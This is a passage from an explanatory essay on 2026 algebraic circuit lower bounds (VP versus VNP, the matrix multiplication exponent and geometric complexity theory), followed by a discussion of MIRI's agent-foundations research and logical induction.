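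On November 24, a direct approach produced a superlinear lower bound for a much easier problem, one in P. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication implies that circuits need at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates, for some η > 0, to check whether the numbers in a list N bits long are all different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplied a Lean proof of the step from OpenAI's theorem about tensor networks to ordinary circuits.

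### Why the method has not reached P versus NP

For unrestricted circuits, the necessary algorithm is still missing. The 3-SAT result does not provide it, because converting a circuit with n inputs and n² gates produces a formula with about n² variables, and solving that formula takes longer than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the same difficulty for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, whose translations into 3-SAT also have too many variables.

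Even the right algorithm would not be enough to prove P ≠ NP. With Williams's original theorem, it would give a lower bound for NEXP, which does not imply one for NP. Murray and Williams showed that a much larger saving, from 2ⁿ to 2^{(1−ε)n} time for circuits with up to 2^{εn} gates, would yield, for every fixed k, a problem in NP that needs circuits with more than nᵏ gates. But the problem could be different for each k, and proving P ≠ NP through circuits requires a single NP problem whose circuit size outgrows every polynomial.

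In November 2026 Chukhin and colleagues used the method to prove that either some problems in NE, a subclass of NEXP, need circuits of nearly the maximum size, or an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP holds. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic proved such an analogue, VP ≠ VNP, by other means. The algebraic alternative is therefore true, so the theorem no longer implies anything about Boolean circuits.

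Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and raised it slightly after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The new algebraic lower bounds, which did not come from Williams's method, had changed his mind.

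## Geometric complexity theory and the 2026 proofs that VP differs from VNP

The algebraic lower bounds that changed Aaronson's mind include a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP differs from VNP. Since 2001, the most ambitious plan for proving it had been Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's geometric complexity theory (GCT). They turned the conjecture into a question about symmetry and hoped to answer it with algebraic geometry and representation theory. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that does not follow this plan.

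### The determinant and the permanent

Both the determinant and the permanent of a square matrix are sums of products. Each product takes one entry from every row and every column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=ad-bc,\qquad \operatorname{perm}\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=ad+bc.$$

For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) compares the work for larger matrices. For a 30 × 30 matrix, each is a sum of 30! products, a number with 33 digits. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts such as Gaussian elimination, and even without division it takes only about 30⁴ = 810,000 operations. A standard formula for the permanent takes about 970 billion, and the work for the best known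 methods roughly doubles with each added row.

If all entries of a matrix are 0 or 1, its permanent counts the ways to match rows with columns, such as workers with jobs they can do. Valiant proved that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

He also proposed studying the question with algebraic circuits, which build a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow, gives the definitions. *VP* contains the families of polynomials that have polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and circuits of polynomial size. *VNP* contains the families that we can write as

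$$f(x)=\sum_{e\in\{0,1\}^r} g(x,e),$$

where g is in VP and r is polynomial. The sum may have exponentially many terms. Valiant proved that the permanent is among the hardest families in VNP over every field in which 1 + 1 ≠ 0. (If 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.) His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, therefore says that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

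A closely related question is how large a determinant must be to express a permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix, replacing b with −b turns the determinant into the permanent. Gábor Szegő showed in 1913 that no choice of signs works for larger matrices, but we can write the permanent of an m × m matrix as the determinant of a larger n × n matrix whose entries are variables, constants or sums of these. The best general construction has n = 2ᵐ − 1. Since determinants have small circuits, VP ≠ VNP implies that n must grow faster than any polynomial in m.

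### The plan of Mulmuley and Sohoni

Suppose that the permanent of an m × m matrix equals an n × n determinant. The two polynomials have different degrees, m and n. To compare them in one space, Mulmuley and Sohoni introduced an extra variable ℓ and multiplied each constant in the large matrix by it. Its determinant then becomes the *padded permanent*

$$\ell^{\,n-m}\operatorname{perm}_m(x),$$

which has degree n. We can now regard both sides as polynomials of degree n in the same n² variables.

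The *orbit* of a polynomial is the set of polynomials we can get from it by invertible linear changes of variables, and its *orbit closure* also includes their limits. For example, the orbit of x² + y² contains x² + ε²y² for every ε ≠ 0. As ε shrinks to zero, these polynomials approach x², which is in the closure but not in the orbit. Writing the permanent as a determinant usually requires a change of variables that is not invertible, but every such change is a limit of invertible ones. So if the m × m permanent can be written as an n × n determinant, the padded permanent is in the orbit closure of that determinant. Mulmuley and Sohoni conjectured that if n is bounded by any fixed polynomial in m, the padded permanent is not in this closure once m is large enough.

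One can prove that a polynomial lies outside an orbit closure by finding a function of the coefficients that is zero on the whole closure but not at that polynomial. For quadratic forms ax² + bxy + cy², the function b² − 4ac is zero on every square (αx + βy)², and therefore on the whole orbit closure of x². It equals 1 for xy, so xy cannot be a limit of squares.

We can reach the same conclusion by counting. There are six independent functions of degree 2 in a, b and c: a², b², c², ab, ac and bc. A change of variables mixes them, but the space they span splits into a five-dimensional space and the line spanned by b² − 4ac, and every change of variables maps each of these two spaces to itself. Neither splits further, so they are called *irreducible representations*. Both occur on the orbit closure of xy, which contains all quadratic forms, but only the five-dimensional one occurs on the orbit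 closure of x².

The functions on any orbit closure split into irreducible representations, and the number of times each type occurs is its *multiplicity*. If the padded permanent were in the determinant's orbit closure, its own orbit closure would lie inside the determinant's. Every function on the smaller set would then be the restriction of a function on the larger one, so no type could occur more often for the permanent than for the determinant. A type that does occur more often is called a *multiplicity obstruction*, and it proves that the permanent does not equal an n × n determinant. It is called an *occurrence obstruction* if it does not occur for the determinant at all, just as the type of b² − 4ac does not occur for x².

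GCT thus had a complete transfer theorem from the start. The intermediate statement was that obstructions exist for every polynomial bound on n, and Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to find them through symmetry. The determinant of X does not change if we replace X with its transpose, or with AXB where det A · det B = 1. Among polynomials of degree n, only multiples of the determinant have all these symmetries, and the permanent's symmetries characterize it in the same way. The determinant's symmetries also limit which types of representation can occur for it, and these limits are *Kronecker coefficients*, whole numbers that describe how products of representations of permutation groups split up. A type whose Kronecker coefficient is zero cannot occur for the determinant, so if it does occur for the permanent, it is an obstruction.

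This focus on symmetry also suggested that GCT could avoid the natural proofs barrier, which applies to proofs based on a property that a good share of all functions have. Very few functions are determined by their symmetries. Mulmuley also hoped to find obstructions with efficient algorithms, so that a fast algorithm for one problem would yield a proof that another problem has none. Williams had a similar idea, but he needed only a small improvement on exhaustive search, while Mulmuley needed a great deal of new representation theory. In a 2009 survey of P versus NP, Fortnow reported that Mulmuley expected the programme to take about 100 years, if it worked at all.

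### Lower bounds and by-products

In 2004 Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved that n must be at least m²/2. Their argument is short and uses no representation theory. Suppose that perm(x) = det A(x), where each entry of A(x) is a linear function of x plus a constant. By the chain rule, the permanent's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) at x has rank at most that of the determinant's Hessian at A(x). If det A(x) = 0, the determinant's Hessian there has rank at most 2n. This applies when x is the m × m matrix whose entries are all 1 except for 1 − m in one corner. Its permanent is zero, because the corner contributes (1 − m)(m − 1)! and the rest of that row contributes (m − 1)(m − 1)!. For m ≥ 3, the permanent's Hessian at this matrix has full rank, m², so m² ≤ 2n.

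Joseph Landsberg, Laurent Manivel and Ressayre extended the bound in 2013 to orbit closures, the setting Mulmuley and Sohoni had proposed. This was progress on GCT's own conjecture, but the conjecture requires n to grow faster than every polynomial, and over the complex numbers the general bound remained quadratic until 2026. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, nobody in more than forty years had proved a circuit lower bound for the permanent that grows faster than m² log m.

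Researchers also tried the method on matrix multiplication, where the relevant measure is *tensor rank*. For two n × n matrices, this is the smallest number of products an algorithm needs if each product multiplies a combination of entries of one matrix by a combination of entries of the other. *Border rank* also allows algorithms that are only approximately correct, to any desired precision. In 2013 Peter Bürgisser and Christian Ikenmeyer used occurrence obstructions to prove that the border rank is at least (3/2)n² − 2. They called this the first significant lower bound from within the programme and noted that Landsberg and Giorgio Ottaviani already had a better one, 2n² − n. Such obstructions do exist in this case, but a quadratic bound cannot show that matrix multiplication takes more than about n² steps.

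Results on other problems were more impressive. Mulmuley had drawn attention to the algorithmic side of invariant theory, including the problem of deciding whether an orbit closure contains zero. In 2016 Ankit Garg, Leonid Gurvits, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson found a polynomial-time algorithm for an important case of this problem. It decides whether a matrix is invertible when its entries are linear expressions in variables that do not commute, so that xy and yx may differ. Their methods also led to algorithms for a family of inequalities in analysis. These results would be valuable even if Valiant's conjecture were false, but they did not bring a proof of it any closer.

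### The missing obstructions

Two results around 2016 severely damaged the original plan. Mulmuley had conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a Kronecker coefficient is positive, as one can for the related Littlewood–Richardson coefficients. But Ikenmeyer, Mulmuley and Michael Walter proved that the problem is NP-hard for Kronecker coefficients. The conjecture is therefore false unless P = NP, and the programme ultimately hoped to prove that P ≠ NP. The result left open whether the problem is easier for the special coefficients that GCT needs.

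Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova then proved that occurrence obstructions cannot separate the permanent from the determinant by more than a fixed polynomial. Once n is at least m²⁵, every type of representation that occurs for the padded permanent also occurs for the determinant. This is largely because of the padding. A type of representation corresponds to a diagram of boxes arranged in rows, and multiplying the permanent by a high power of ℓ forces nearly all the boxes into the first row. Only rather special types remain, and they all occur for the determinant.

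This result blocks one form of GCT, but Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova pointed out that it does not rule out multiplicity obstructions, which Mulmuley and Sohoni had also proposed. These arise when a type occurs for both polynomials but more often for the permanent. In 2019 Julian Dörfler, Ikenmeyer and Panova gave a smaller example of two families of polynomials that multiplicities can separate but occurrences alone cannot. Ikenmeyer and Umangathan Kandasamy then proved further separations by using symmetries to bound multiplicities, much as the original plan intended. Others suggested avoiding the padding by replacing the determinant with a product of many matrices, which can have whatever degree the comparison requires.

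The reply is mathematically sound, but it made the intermediate statement harder to prove. An occurrence obstruction only requires showing that one number is zero and another is not, whereas a multiplicity obstruction usually requires good estimates of two large numbers. The examples supported the logic of the method, but the polynomials in them were already easy to distinguish by other means. Nobody had a multiplicity obstruction that gave a superpolynomial bound for the permanent.

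### The proofs of November 23

Anthropic released its proof first, and OpenAI followed less than four hours later. As Faisal (2026) reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and formalized the result in about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's paper has 30 pages and its Lean proof 440,000 lines. For the permanent of an m × m matrix, the lower bounds on circuit size are

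$$2^{\Omega((\log m)^{4/3})}\quad\text{(Anthropic)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{\Omega((\log m)^{5/4})}\quad\text{(OpenAI)},$$

where Ω(…) hides a positive constant factor. Anthropic's bound is the same as m raised to a constant times (log m)^{1/3}. That exponent grows without limit, so the bound beats every polynomial, but it grows very slowly. The best known circuits have size about 2ᵐ, so there is still an enormous gap.

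Fortnow describes Anthropic's proof as using "essentially no algebraic geometry". It starts from a variant of the *asymptotic spectrum*, a theory that Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s to compare tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. This splits the problem into two cases, and the proof uses a rank argument for one and diagonalization for the other. Aaronson thought the two companies' techniques looked similar, with a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization. Neither proof uses GCT. Diagonalization is presumably also how they get past the natural proofs barrier, so the symmetries Mulmuley relied on were not the only way around it.

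Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, derives VP ≠ VNP again in a way that shows how tensors come into it. Take a graph with k vertices and give each edge a label from a finite set. Each vertex has its own block of variables, and the labels on its edges pick out one of them. Multiply the k chosen variables, then add these products over all possible labellings. For a triangle whose three vertices hold the matrices A, B and C, the result is

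$$\sum_{i,j,l}A_{ij}B_{jl}C_{li},$$

which is the trace of the product ABC.

Let N be the largest number of variables at any vertex. These polynomials are in VNP, because VNP allows sums over exponentially many labellings. If VP equalled VNP, they would all have circuits of size at most about (kN)ᶜ, for a single constant c. But Zhou proves that for each k, some graphs with k vertices have polynomials that need circuits of size about N^{a√k}, where a is a positive constant. Choosing k so that a√k is larger than c and then letting N grow gives a contradiction. The argument relies only on lower bounds whose exponents increase without limit as the graphs get larger, not on an explicit growth rate for the permanent.

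### The approximate version

GCT's conjecture is stronger than the question about exact determinants, because an orbit closure contains limits. A limit can be easier to reach than an exact expression. For instance,

$$x^2y=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{(x+\varepsilon y)^3-x^3}{3\varepsilon},$$

so two cubes are enough to approximate x²y as closely as we like, although x²y is not a combination of two cubes. *Debordering* means bounding the cost of an exact computation in terms of an approximate one. *Recent Advances in Debordering Methods* (2025), a survey, places it at the centre of the relationship between Valiant's question and the GCT version. Without a debordering theorem, a lower bound for exact circuits does not settle the GCT version.

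According to 新智元, OpenAI's paper closes this gap by also proving its bound for circuits that only approximate the permanent. The Lean proof covers exact circuits. The bound for approximating circuits settles the conjecture of Mulmuley and Sohoni. If the padded permanent is in the orbit closure of the n × n determinant, then setting ℓ = 1 makes the permanent a limit of n × n determinants, which all have circuits of size polynomial in n. OpenAI's bound then implies that n grows faster than any polynomial in m.

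Since the padded permanent lies outside the closure, some polynomial function of the coefficients must vanish on the closure but not at the padded permanent, as b² − 4ac did for xy and x². This does not imply that multiplicity obstructions exist, because multiplicities contain less information than the functions themselves. They might still be no larger for the permanent than for the determinant. So the conjecture that GCT was meant to prove is now a theorem, but the intermediate statement that these obstructions exist remains open.

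### The matrix multiplication exponent

A day later OpenAI settled the other problem on which researchers had tested GCT, which was to find the exponent ω of matrix multiplication. This is the smallest number for which we can multiply two n × n matrices in about n^ω operations, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. The method taught in school takes about n³ operations, and Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81. By August 2026 the upper bound had fallen to about 2.371. OpenAI reduced it to 2.258 in September and to 9/4 in October, and on November 24 it proved that 9/4 is also a lower bound.

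Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) states that any arithmetic circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices, over any field, needs at least n^{2.25}/2 multiplications or divisions. Bill Gasarch, who wrote the post, had thought that the exponent 9/4 might be optimal but had never considered that somebody might prove it. He compares this to angle trisection, which people believed was impossible long before they had any idea what a proof would look like. Aaronson had not expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

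Zhou's account of the proof uses the sum for the trace of ABC, in which each index is shared by two of the three matrices. Strassen's theory considers all consistent ways to assign a score to every tensor. The score of a combined tensor is the sum of the scores of its parts, and applying linear maps to a tensor never raises its score. One bit of information shared by all three matrices has score 1. If p, q and r are the scores of a bit shared by A and B, by B and C, and by C and A, then Strassen's duality theorem implies that ω is the largest possible value of p + q + r.

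One consistent set of prices comes from separating A from the other two matrices, so that p = r = 1 and q = 0. This gives the old lower bound of 2. For the upper bound, Zhou had shown that all consistent prices satisfy

$$(x+y+z)^2\ge 4(pxy+qyz+rzx)$$

for all nonnegative x, y and z. Setting x = y = z = 1 gives 9 ≥ 4(p + q + r), so ω is at most 9/4.

To show that ω is at least 9/4, one needs a set of prices that reaches this limit and is consistent for all tensors, not just these three. OpenAI found such prices using geometry. Place A, B and C at the ends of three segments of length 1 that meet at a point. Each pair is then at distance 2, and these distances serve as the prices of bits shared by two matrices. On the same scale, a bit shared by all three costs 8/3. Dividing by 8/3 to make that price 1 gives

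$$p+q+r=\frac{2+2+2}{8/3}=\frac94.$$

The hard part is extending the prices to all other tensors. OpenAI did this with spaces of nonpositive curvature, in which triangles are never fatter than they would be in a flat plane. As Zhou presents it, the argument uses distances and inequalities between prices and does not compare multiplicities of representations.

For matrix multiplication, unlike the permanent, the approximate version needs no separate proof. Dario Bini showed in 1980 that approximate algorithms lead to exact ones with the same exponent. If the border rank for some n were below n^{9/4}, applying the approximate algorithm recursively would give an exponent below 9/4, contradicting OpenAI's theorem. The border rank is therefore at least n^{9/4}, which exceeds 2n² for every n above 16. For all but small matrices, this improves on the bounds of about 2n² that researchers had obtained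 with algebraic geometry and representation theory.

### Boolean circuits

Neither theorem settles P versus NP. Fortnow explains that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even its closest Boolean analogue, which says that circuits of polynomial size and depth O((log n)²) cannot solve the counting problems that are as hard as the permanent. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, because an algebraic circuit must compute the right polynomial using only addition and multiplication, whereas a Boolean circuit can manipulate the digits of its inputs in any way. Algebraic circuits are also easier to analyse in one respect. A randomized algorithm can quickly decide whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial, but deciding whether even a two-layer Boolean circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. Gasarch notes that the lower bound for matrix multiplication does not extend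 to Boolean circuits either.

Outside experts were impressed by the result but cautious about P versus NP. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist the result went far beyond earlier techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought that P versus NP would still require new methods. On December 3, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle the problem soon. Aaronson had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same results. They disagree mostly about whether AI will find the missing technique, since Aaronson does not suggest that the algebraic proofs already contain it.

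### What GCT contributed to its target

GCT contributed little to proving Valiant's conjecture. Anthropic's paper cites Mulmuley among many other researchers, but neither proof, as described, uses the representation theory at the centre of the programme. Fortnow wrote that he could not say what becomes of GCT now. However, the stronger, approximate conjecture that OpenAI's bound settles came from GCT. The programme also led researchers to extend the quadratic bound to orbit closures, and it produced valuable algorithms for other problems.

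Deligne also bypassed an unproved intermediate statement, but his proof still relied on Grothendieck's étale cohomology. The new proofs of VP ≠ VNP seem to need nothing comparable from GCT. So if nobody has a credible way to prove the intermediate statement, a transfer theorem is a poor guide to whether the route will succeed.

By 2017 an observer had good reasons to doubt the original plan. After sixteen years, the best lower bound for the permanent was still quadratic and had come from second derivatives. Occurrence obstructions could not work, and the hoped-for algorithm for Kronecker coefficients almost certainly did not exist. GCT researchers, including Mulmuley, had proved both negative results. These theorems gave others better grounds for changing course than another decade of slow progress would have.

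Identifying the better alternative would have been much harder. Strassen had developed the asymptotic spectrum for matrix multiplication, and in more than thirty years it had not yielded a proof that ω is greater than 2. Judged by lower bounds for its main target, it looked no more promising than GCT. Aaronson calls the new proofs of VP ≠ VNP a more direct route, and they are more direct than GCT. But they also depend on an existing theory of tensors, and the proof for matrix multiplication uses the geometry of curved spaces. The evidence against GCT in 2017 was therefore a reason to doubt that particular plan, but not to expect that methods already in use on the permanent would do better.

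## Agent foundations and logical induction

*Agent foundations*, the best-known indirect route in AI alignment, began without the exact target and transfer theorem that geometric complexity theory had from the start. It was the main agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to technical research in 2013. MIRI wanted to understand first how an idealized agent should reason, make decisions and trust its own later judgement. That understanding was then supposed to help people build safe AI systems.

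### The rocket argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended this order of work in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue the institute published in 2018. It is set in a world where people have aeroplanes and are thinking about rockets, but have not discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Beth works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", and Alfonso cannot see why she spends her time on cannonballs.

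Beth's first premise is that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Pointing its nose at the Moon does not work, and neither does pointing it at where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives, no matter who launches it. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in the same position, because nobody knows how to direct a very capable system at any chosen goal, however good their intentions.

Her second premise is that real-world complications will not make a plan work if it already fails in a simple model. Even in Beth's calculations, which leave out the atmosphere, the rocket misses. Alfonso answers that the pilot can steer on the way. Beth suspects that steering fins stop working high up, so a pilot could make small corrections to a good course but could not fix a bad one. The corresponding worry about AI is that methods for correcting today's models will fail on much more capable ones.

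Third, Beth thinks that researchers should start with a simple problem that anyone able to reach the Moon would find easy. Hers is to find the speed at which an ideal cannonball, fired on a perfectly round Earth without air, would circle the planet forever. She knows that no rocket will be launched from a cannon. But as long as nobody can solve this problem, nobody can plan a flight to the Moon either. With Newton's laws the solution takes one line. Gravity must supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the ball on a circle of the Earth's radius R, so v²/R = g and

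$$v=\sqrt{gR}\approx 7.9\ \text{km/s}.$$

Fourth, even simple problems may require new mathematics. Beth's colleagues are trying to add up more and more vectors that get smaller and smaller, a problem they call "logical undiscreteness" and the reader recognizes as calculus. MIRI's counterpart was *logical uncertainty*, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements one has not had time to check.

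The last premise is a standard for judging proposals. Beth gives a plan roughly a 0% chance if it merely seems like it might work, and might go up to about 85% under the best conditions if it seems certain to work in principle. A theorem about a rocket in a vacuum would be a reason to think a landing is possible, though it would not guarantee one.

The argument is persuasive partly because readers already know Newtonian mechanics, so they can see that the cannonball is the right problem. Beth cannot, and she admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions are important. Researchers working on the wrong idealized problem could make the same defense. The dialogue therefore explains why useful foundational work can look irrelevant, but gives no reason to think that MIRI had chosen the right foundations.

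The history of spaceflight also weakens the comparison. *The Principia* appeared in 1687, but *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that astrodynamics didn't really develop until the 1930s. Newtonian mechanics helped engineers reach the Moon, but they also had to solve many other problems, some at least as difficult. They also had an agreed target, whereas alignment researchers disagree about theirs. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay on MIRI's research that uses the same analogy, treats choosing the target as a separate task.

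### A market in mathematical statements

Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies this, as it implies every mathematical truth, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must already be certain of it. But someone who has not calculated the digit should give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues found a way to make sense of such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016).

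"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence φ in a formal language has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on day n means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% on that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. Every day, a slow *deductive process*, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of theorems.

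A trader is a program that buys and sells shares in sentences to profit from mistakes in the prices. On day n it chooses how many shares of each sentence to trade, and it must run in time polynomial in n. Some shares never pay out because the deductive process never proves or refutes their sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*, meaning every assignment of true or false to sentences that agrees with the theorems proved so far and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

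If Tᵢ is the trade on day i and 𝕎 a plausible world, the relevant values are

$$\mathbb W\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\quad\text{for all days } n \text{ and all worlds } \mathbb W \text{ plausible on day } n.$$

The trader *exploits* the market if these values have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it. Polynomial time is a convenient definition of "efficient", but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that it is not crucial.

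For example, suppose that a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share daily. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day t, the trader's losses never exceed t/2 dollars. From then on, the n shares bought by day n are worth n dollars in every plausible world and cost n/2 dollars, so the profit grows without bound. A market that satisfies the criterion therefore cannot keep the price at 50 cents forever.

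### How the algorithm defeats every trader

Prices are hard to set because they depend on the trades, which depend on the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it otherwise, the market can't settle at any price. The definition of a trader therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

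With this requirement, the algorithm can set prices against any single trader. Let V(φ) be the price of φ, and let T(φ) be the number of shares the trader would buy at the prices V, with sales counted as negative. Now adjust each price by the rule

$$V(\varphi)\;\mapsto\;\max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi)+T(\varphi))\bigr).$$

This rule is continuous and keeps all prices between 0 and 1, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit in any world. The algorithm searches for rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain therefore never exceeds $1.

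To deal with all efficient traders at once, the algorithm combines them into a single trader. It goes through a list of them, adding one more each day, and makes a copy of trader k for every budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scales down each copy's trades so that the copy never loses more than b dollars. The combined trader makes all these trades together, with weight 2^{−k−b} for each copy. Its losses can never exceed

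$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$$

dollars. If trader k exploited the market, one of its copies would also gain without limit. The copy's small weight would slow the combined trader's gains but not stop them, and the other copies could cost it at most $2. But the algorithm has chosen prices at which the combined trader never gains more than $1. Hence no efficient trader exploits the market.

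### Learning patterns and trusting later beliefs

The criterion alone implies many properties, including *provability induction*. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are extremely long. If the price kept falling below 1 − ε for some fixed ε > 0, a trader with an initial stake of $1 could buy a share, wait until the deductive process proved the sentence, and repeat, gaining at least ε each time.

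The reasoner can therefore come to believe each theorem long before anyone proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many correct formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy had reason to believe the next one.

Another property is a form of self-trust. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\bigr)\gtrsim p.$$

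If the reasoner learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would now give φ a probability of about p or more. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a continuous one, because sentences about the reasoner's own future probabilities would make the sharp version false. This result mattered to MIRI because an agent that can improve itself has to decide whether to trust the improved version. Kurt Gödel and others showed in the 1930s that strong forms of such trust are impossible for formal proof systems.

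### The missing link to safety

These theorems solve much of an old problem, which the statistician I. J. Good had recognized by 1950, but none of them concerns the safety of an AI system. Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets the criterion a logical inductor. It has beliefs but no goals, takes no actions, and cannot decide which question to think about next.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They prove that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor takes to become nearly certain of a provable sentence. Such a function would let us decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no algorithm can do.

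They hoped for a looser connection. Practical AI systems will rely on approximations, but engineers might more easily make them reliable by relating them to an ideal algorithm with known properties. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s was a precedent. It describes an uncomputable predictor, but its idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in machine learning.

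The proposed link to safety was therefore an analogy. Alpöge and Claude also began with an analogy when they adapted Stepanov's argument, but they had an exact target and could check whether each step brought them closer to it. Nobody had a comparable way to test whether logical induction brought them closer to solving alignment. It counted as partial progress only for people who already believed that logical uncertainty was one of the main obstacles to alignment.

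The theory also left open a question that matters for decision-making, which is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Now that Wiles has proved the theorem, assuming it is false strictly implies every statement, because it leads to a contradiction. An agent that knows its own program faces a similar difficulty when it compares its options, because it has to consider what would happen if the program produced an output that it will not produce. Logical inductors may handle such questions sensibly before the deductive process settles them, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no theorem that guaranteed this.

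### Realism about rationality

Critics of agent foundations questioned whether ideal agents can teach us much about real ones. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* credits the phrase "realism about rationality" to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who introduced it in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum has an exact formula. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for a particular organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. If intelligence is like fitness, a theory of perfect reasoning may reveal little about the AI systems people build.

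Defenders of the work replied that it does not need intelligence to be as precise a concept as momentum. Biologists learned a great deal from the theory of evolution even though fitness is a messy concept. They also said that the purpose of logical induction is to describe reasoners with limited computing power, not perfect ones.

Ngo accepted that a theory of intelligence would be valuable but doubted that researchers would find it by studying limiting cases. Charles Darwin arrived at natural selection largely by observing real organisms, and it is not clear what a perfectly fit organism would be. This objection is stronger than the original one because it concerns the method and applies even if a theory of intelligence is possible. Ngo later moved close to the position called realism, but that does not show that MIRI was studying the right idealization.

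Strong optimization tends to exploit any gap between what we measure and what we want. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that some definitions leave no such gap. Suppose a device leaks a radio signal. If engineers only ensure that the signal has zero correlation with the device's secrets, an attacker may still recover them from more complicated statistics. If the signal has zero *mutual information* with the secrets, no analysis of it can recover anything about them. Wentworth wants similarly robust definitions for concepts such as goals and human values. The example shows what a successful theory could provide, but it relies on a concept that Claude Shannon had already found. Nobody has shown that a comparable definition of human values exists.

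Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued in the same year that most other alignment plans avoid the hardest part of the problem. In Soares's view, an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to many new situations while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. If so, methods that work on weaker systems could fail just when failure becomes most dangerous. Supporters of experimental work can answer that the safest way to find out is to study systems only slightly more capable than existing ones. Even if Soares is right about the other plans, this supports agent foundations only if its theories solve the problem that the others miss, and logical induction does not address that problem.

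### Open Philanthropy's assessments

The dispute was still largely informal when Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, examined MIRI's research in 2016. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with some preference for results by newer staff. Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about systems that reason about themselves.

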